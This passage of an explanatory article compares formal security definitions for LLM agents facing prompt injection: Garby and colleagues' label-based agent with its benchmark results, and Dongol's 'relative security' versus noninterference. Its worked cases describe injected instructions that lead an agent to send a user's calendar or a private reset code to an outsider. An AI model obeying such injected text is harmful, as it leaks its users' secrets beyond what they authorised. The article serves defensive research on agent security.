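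Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing untrusted data can't weaken the protection of secrets. Their proof relies on writing each label as a pair, one part for trust and one for secrecy, so that a program can change the trust part without changing the secrecy part.

They also built an agent in the language and tested it on simulated banking tasks. The agent first practises on artificial data, so that untrusted text can't influence the code it writes. Using GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the tasks when nobody attacked it. CaMeL, an earlier defence based on similar ideas, completed 67% with its security checks off and 38% with them on. Each figure comes from only 48 runs and has a margin of error of around 20 percentage points or more. The new agent also enforced only some of CaMeL's policies.

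Across three models, the agent was attacked in 1,296 runs and resisted in all but two. The theorem doesn't rule out such failures, because the agent may endorse untrusted data.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys strangers

Some tasks require influence that noninterference forbids. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests by sending the user's availability to whoever asks. The reply a stranger receives depends on the user's calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference even when it does what the user wants. A policy can list permitted disclosures, but every task needs its own list.

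Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan, which a trusted planner fixes before either reads untrusted text, and the same monitor allows or denies each of their tool calls. But the reference agent's model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if all its leaks also occur in the reference agent.

A leak here is a pair of possible secrets that an outsider can tell apart by sending the same text in two runs, one with each secret, and observing different results. The outsider must then also be able to tell the same two secrets apart by interacting with the reference agent, although this may require sending a different text.

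Two of Dongol's cases show how this works:

| | Calendar | Reset code |
|---|---|---|
| What the user authorised | Sending the calendar to anyone who requests a meeting | The same, though the agent can also read a private reset code |
| What an injected instruction makes the agent do | Send the calendar without a meeting request | Send the reset code as well |
| Could the reference agent reveal the same secret? | Yes, in reply to a genuine request | No |
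| Noninterference | Fails | Fails |
| Relative security | Holds | Fails |

In the calendar case, the agent did something the user hadn't authorised, but the outsider could have learned the same thing by asking for a meeting. Relative security measures what an injection lets outsiders learn beyond what they could already find out, not whether the agent obeyed it.

Dongol also proves that any plan is relatively secure if, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. The proof assumes that each injected instruction makes a single call and that the model's choice of when to obey doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses.

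This defence makes the agent less useful, because an agent that loses its email tool after reading a message can't reply to it. The definition doesn't measure this loss, since the reference agent loses the tool too. A monitor that blocked everything would be perfectly secure by this definition, so developers have to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

The theorem also assumes an observer who sees the content and order of the agent's outgoing calls but not their timing. It compares only runs in which the same number of calls reach the observer between consecutive untrusted texts. One of Dongol's example agents is secure against this observer but leaks information to an observer who can also time its messages.

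Even when all its assumptions hold, the definition can allow a large leak. Suppose the plan lets an outsider guess a four-digit code and tells them whether the guess is right. The outsider could tell any two codes apart by guessing one of them, so the reference agent can distinguish every pair. If an injected instruction makes the real agent reveal the whole code at once, that agent is still relatively secure, but the outsider learns 13.3 bits instead of the 0.0015 bits that a single guess provides on average. Dongol therefore defines a stricter version, in which the choice of text for the reference agent can't depend on the secrets, and the agent that reveals the code fails it.

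Dongol's framework covers only leaks, so it does not address an injected instruction that tricks an agent into deleting files without revealing anything. It also leaves out systems of several agents, side channels, probabilistic guarantees, mistakes by the planner, and tools whose replies depend on the request, such as search engines. Finally, it excludes agents that choose each step as they go, as many useful agents do, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent to compare them with.

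### When to demand full noninterference

Full noninterference is the right requirement when a task can be done perfectly without any of the influence that noninterference forbids. Two customers of the same online service don't need to affect what each other sees, and an agent that summarises emails for its user doesn't need to send anything to the people who wrote them. In such cases, relative security and noninterference can coincide. Dongol shows that if the plan makes no outgoing calls, a relatively secure agent also satisfies noninterference against an observer who sees only the content and order of calls.

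If the task requires some influence, the requirement has to be that the agent adds no more than that. Gray and Syverson accept that their ideal doesn't suit real systems, which are too complex to be both perfectly secure and useful enough. Either the reference agent or a list of permitted disclosures can define what the task requires. The list is safer if the plan itself might reveal too much, because a relatively secure agent may reveal anything the plan does.

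One agent can need both standards for different information. The meeting assistant's replies have to depend on the calendar, but nothing it sends to strangers should depend on the reset code. The same applies to what strangers can influence. A stranger's email should affect the meeting time the assistant proposes, but not the user's bank transfers.
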